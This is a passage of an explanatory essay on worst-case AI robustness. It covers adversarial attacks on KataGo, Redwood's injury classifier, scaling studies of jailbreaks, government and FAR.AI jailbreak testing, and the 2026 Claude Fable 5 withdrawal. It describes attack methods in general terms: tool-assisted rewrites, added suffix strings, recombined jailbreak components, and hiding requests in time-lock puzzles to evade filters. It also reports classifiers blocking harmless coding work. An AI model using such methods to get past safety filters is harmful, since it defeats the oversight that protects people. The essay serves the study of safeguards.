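There is better evidence that the defences increased the computation needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues found that reaching a given win rate took more computing power against the patched KataGo than against the original. They thought that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing power to be practical. *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the later experiments, also reports that new attacks took more training than attacks on the undefended program. One of the cyclic attackers made nearly the same shape inside every ring, which may mean that the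 defence had left it fewer weaknesses to exploit.

More search also helps the defender. The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender went from 512 to 4,096 visits. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that the gift attack and the fresh attacker's method work by delaying the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect, which would explain why extra search is so effective against them. This explanation does not cover the larger-ring attack, which still won more than half its games at 65,536 visits.

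When an attacker stops improving, it is hard to tell whether few failures remain or the attacker is stuck. The fresh attacker's progress stalled at high search, although the defender was still vulnerable there. The ninth attacker won 42% of games against the same defender at 65,536 visits. The original cyclic attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Developers who stopped testing during that period could have concluded that KataGo was robust.

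Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. They also assumed that the victim program does not learn during an attack, and one that did might be harder to exploit.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a more direct test of adversarial training as a route to worst-case alignment, in a project Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three sentences from a story and had it write one more. The new sentence must not introduce an injury to any character, so a second network, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system discarded any that scored too high. An injurious sentence that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe. Paid contractors acted as the overseer by labelling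 which passages contained injuries.

The team could make the classifier very strict with little loss of quality. They set it to reject any sentence it rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. This threw out more than half of the proposed sentences, but the language model could generate replacements. When raters compared filtered with unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality. This supports Christiano's hope that a system can keep a wide margin from catastrophe and stay useful, at least on this narrow task. Ziegler and colleagues caution that the result might not hold for open-ended writing.

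They then attacked the classifier in three rounds, retraining it on the results each time. First, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the last round, contractors rewrote passages using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most.

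Even before adversarial training, the cautious threshold made failures rare. Redwood Research estimated that about 0.003% of the system's outputs would contain an injury, so finding one by random sampling would require checking about 30,000 outputs and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find a failure in about 13 minutes, for about $8. Most of the saving came from deliberate searching, since contractors without the tool took only 20 minutes.

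Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, to 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. The failures they found also seemed milder, though this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. On ordinary story passages, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious ones both before and after the training, so accidental failures were already too rare for the test to show a small improvement.

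### What a doubling is worth

Oliver Habryka, commenting on Redwood's announcement, argued that the techniques had not substantially increased robustness. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unassisted person could not find a failure. He thought several successive doublings of robustness might eventually provide real safety, but he expected the first to be the easiest.

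Ziegler replied that he too had hoped for more, but that the classifier was robust compared with ordinary machine learning models. He guessed that an unassisted person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure in the final version. He also thought the classifier had seen too few examples, only about 4,900 from the tool-assisted attack, and expected larger models to learn more from each one.

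Four months after the announcement, Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), took a more negative view in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He said the team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell, and had fallen well short. In about 40 minutes, a colleague had used the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass. In a note added to the original announcement, Redwood said its tone had been too positive.

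Ziegler did not think the project showed that adversarial training cannot work, because the team had made avoidable mistakes. The classifier had not even learned from the attacks it trained on. With an ordinary 50% cut-off, it judged more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites safe, although most contained injuries. Contractors trying to push the score as low as possible had written borderline cases, so the classifier had little training on blatant ones. The team had also updated it only once during the tool-assisted round, which let contractors keep reusing the same tricks.

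Even the doubling may overstate the gain. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks and flag text in that style more readily. An attacker who wrote differently might then find the classifier little harder to fool. Similarly, the Go defences worked against familiar attacks but failed against variations.

Another commenter, Quintin Pope, showed that GPT-3 could recognise the exploding-eyes sentence as violent when told to work through the passage step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood answered that this was unsurprising, because the sentence came from an attack on one particular classifier. To compare the two models fairly, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and measure how long it took to find a failure.

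The deeper problem for alignment was the task, because the classifier could miss an injury just by failing to understand the passage, which is a benign failure in Christiano's sense. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that would reveal little about whether training can remove harmful behaviour from a model that understands what it is doing. Ziegler proposed counting only vividly described injuries and training the story-writing model itself to avoid them. A model could then fail only if it could describe an injury vividly, so it should also be able to learn not to.

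## Do larger language models and better safeguards stop jailbreaks?

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked whether language models trained to be helpful and harmless stay that way on worst-case inputs. Since then, the failure researchers have studied most is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers might hope to stop jailbreaks by building larger models, letting models reason longer before answering, or spending more on safeguards.

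### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong, for six tasks: detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two replies, picking the more harmless of two replies, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. In a seventh task, they measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

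Howe and colleagues used three attacks, each of which adds a short string to the input. The first picks the string at random, as a baseline. The second uses the model's gradients, like most attacks on image classifiers, and the third doesn't need access to the model's internals. The team counted an attack as successful only if the model had handled the same input correctly without the string, so ordinary mistakes didn't count as a lack of robustness.

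Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On the film review task, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about fifty times smaller, and size made no difference on the word-length task. In the Qwen2.5 family, size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

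The chat models were an exception, because each larger one resisted attacks better than the last. Unlike the classifiers, they had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it.

Their adversarial training experiments support this explanation. Each round added 200 new attacked examples to the training pool. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Unlike with image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or rose. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, but they used more computing power overall because each round required more.

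Robustness also carried over to some new attacks. Models trained against the gradient attack resisted the weaker attack that does not use gradients. When the attacker moved the added string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably kept its robustness when the attacker moved the string to the beginning, though the team ran that test only once per model. Larger models generalise further than smaller ones, but their robustness still depends on where a meaningless string appears, which a person would hardly think important. The Go programs failed in a similar way when attackers changed the shape of a ring.

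### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computing power

Attackers benefit from computing power too. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the compute spent on the attack, both before and after adversarial training. They then asked how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie roughly along a straight line, which corresponds to the formula

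A = c × D^s

Here A is the compute an attack needs, D is the compute used for adversarial training, and c and s are constants for a given model. If the slope s is 1, doubling the training compute doubles the compute an attack needs. If s is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the training compute multiplies the compute an attack needs by only about 1.4 (2^0.5), and a tenfold increase in the compute an attack needs requires a hundred times as much training compute.

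On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia model, so attackers gain if both sides double their compute. The slope was even worse for defenders when the attack differed from the one used in training. However, with the same amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

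This is one of the more encouraging results for worst-case alignment, but applying it there requires a long extrapolation. The largest model in the comparison had about 12 billion parameters and did a simple task. The trend also concerns the effort needed to reach a 2% attack success rate, and a defender could come out ahead on that measure while many failures remained. Finally, the attacks were built separately for each input, whereas someone who finds a jailbreak that works on many requests needs less effort for each one.

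Defenders could also be in a better position than these experiments suggest. Howe and colleagues note that there are ways to generate training attacks with less compute, which might improve the slope, and that companies combine adversarial training with other safeguards.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more computing power when it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against the attacks. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased. Extra search helped the Go programs in much the same way.

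However, longer reasoning helped less when the rules about what to refuse were ambiguous, since a model can reason carefully and still interpret them in the attacker's favour. Some attacks also made the models reason less or waste their reasoning, so the benefit depends on the attacker not controlling how the model reasons.

The benefit of longer reasoning may also depend on keeping the reasoning private. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, found that longer reasoning helped smaller open models too, but made them less robust if attackers could see the reasoning. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to write something harmful in its reasoning, even if its final answer is a refusal.

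### What investment in safeguards has achieved

The UK government's AI Security Institute tries to jailbreak leading models before and after release, often working with the companies that build them. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are single, reusable attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) summarises about two years of this work. The institute had broken every model it had tested, but some had become much harder to break. One model took about 10 minutes, while another released six months later took more than seven hours.

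Both times are rough measures. The institute broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes included little or no research. But Davies said his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve, so the later model faced a stronger attacker. A fortyfold increase is still far larger than the doubling Redwood achieved with its injury filter.

Davies attributed the improvement mainly to targeted work by the companies, such as separate classifiers that detect harmful conversations. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions were only slightly more robust. Their scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

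The protection is also uneven. For one model, the institute needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, where the developer had concentrated its efforts, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Times for different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies saw much less progress for models whose weights are public, because attackers can modify the weights to remove the safeguards.

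These results are evidence against the hope that language models will become reliable in the worst case just by becoming more capable. They are more encouraging about deliberate work on safeguards, but that work has covered only a few of the things that could go wrong. Developers chose to guard against biological misuse because they could foresee it, but worst-case alignment would also have to cover catastrophes that nobody has listed.

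By July 2026, an automated search could no longer break the best-defended models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models under the same conditions. The researchers split known jailbreaks into components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find one with the toolkit.

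FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. For Grok 4.5, finding a jailbreak that worked in every domain cost $58, and finding one for cyber misuse alone cost $24. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use.

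Like AutoAttack for image classifiers, the automated search relies on known techniques rather than adaptive attacks. FAR.AI says that the main figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that human expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also deliberately left out some attacks. A cost above $14,000 would deter many casual users, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

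### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, one of these well-defended models, over a jailbreak that was not universal. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that outside testers, government bodies and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

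Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon took its findings to the administration on 11 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

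US officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Other officials said the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask.

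Accounts also differ on what the government wanted. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak and reluctantly imposed the controls when the company didn't cooperate. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. Fixing one known jailbreak is a much smaller task than guaranteeing that none exist. But Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness of this kind.

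The government's concern had a reasonable basis. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, the public version might be dangerous too. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether to judge a system by its worst known failure or by how much harm its failures are likely to do.

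Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A few days earlier, when the government cleared Mythos 5 for some users, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials.

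The 99% figure is for a single known technique. KataGo's developer also stopped particular attacks almost completely, but new versions of those attacks soon succeeded. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that it expected people to find more. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the successful ones through monitoring.

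The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic already set its classifiers to reject many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous. This is similar to Christiano's idea of staying far from catastrophic actions. A wide margin had almost no downside for Redwood's injury filter, but in cybersecurity it blocks useful work, because an attacker and a defender may need the same information about the same flaw. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports Moussouris's argument that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision.

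Five months later, Anthropic held back models on its own initiative. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). So a safeguard that is good enough for one model may be inadequate for the next, because jailbreaking a more capable model can do more damage. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that developers can make the risks of AI very small but never zero.

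### A mathematical limit on filters

Part of the difficulty may be unavoidable for any safeguard that uses less computing power than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for filters that read each prompt and decide whether to pass it to the model. Companies want such filters to be fast and cheap, so a filter usually does much less computation than the model.

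Ball and colleagues show that for some possible language models, an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell apart from harmless ones. More training data or a better design would not help the filter. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone does a set amount of computation. If a prompt hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, the model may have enough computing power to recover the request while the filter does not. Hubinger's RSA-2048 example also relies on a computation that is too hard for the overseer.

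The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It shows only that some models have this weakness, not that every deployed model would recover a hidden request and act on it. It does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, though running one could roughly double the computation needed for each answer.

The result also does not rule out a safeguard inside the model. A model that deciphers a hidden request could recognise that it is harmful and refuse. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot leave judgement to an external filter and must build it into the model. Their proof does not show whether training can do that reliably.
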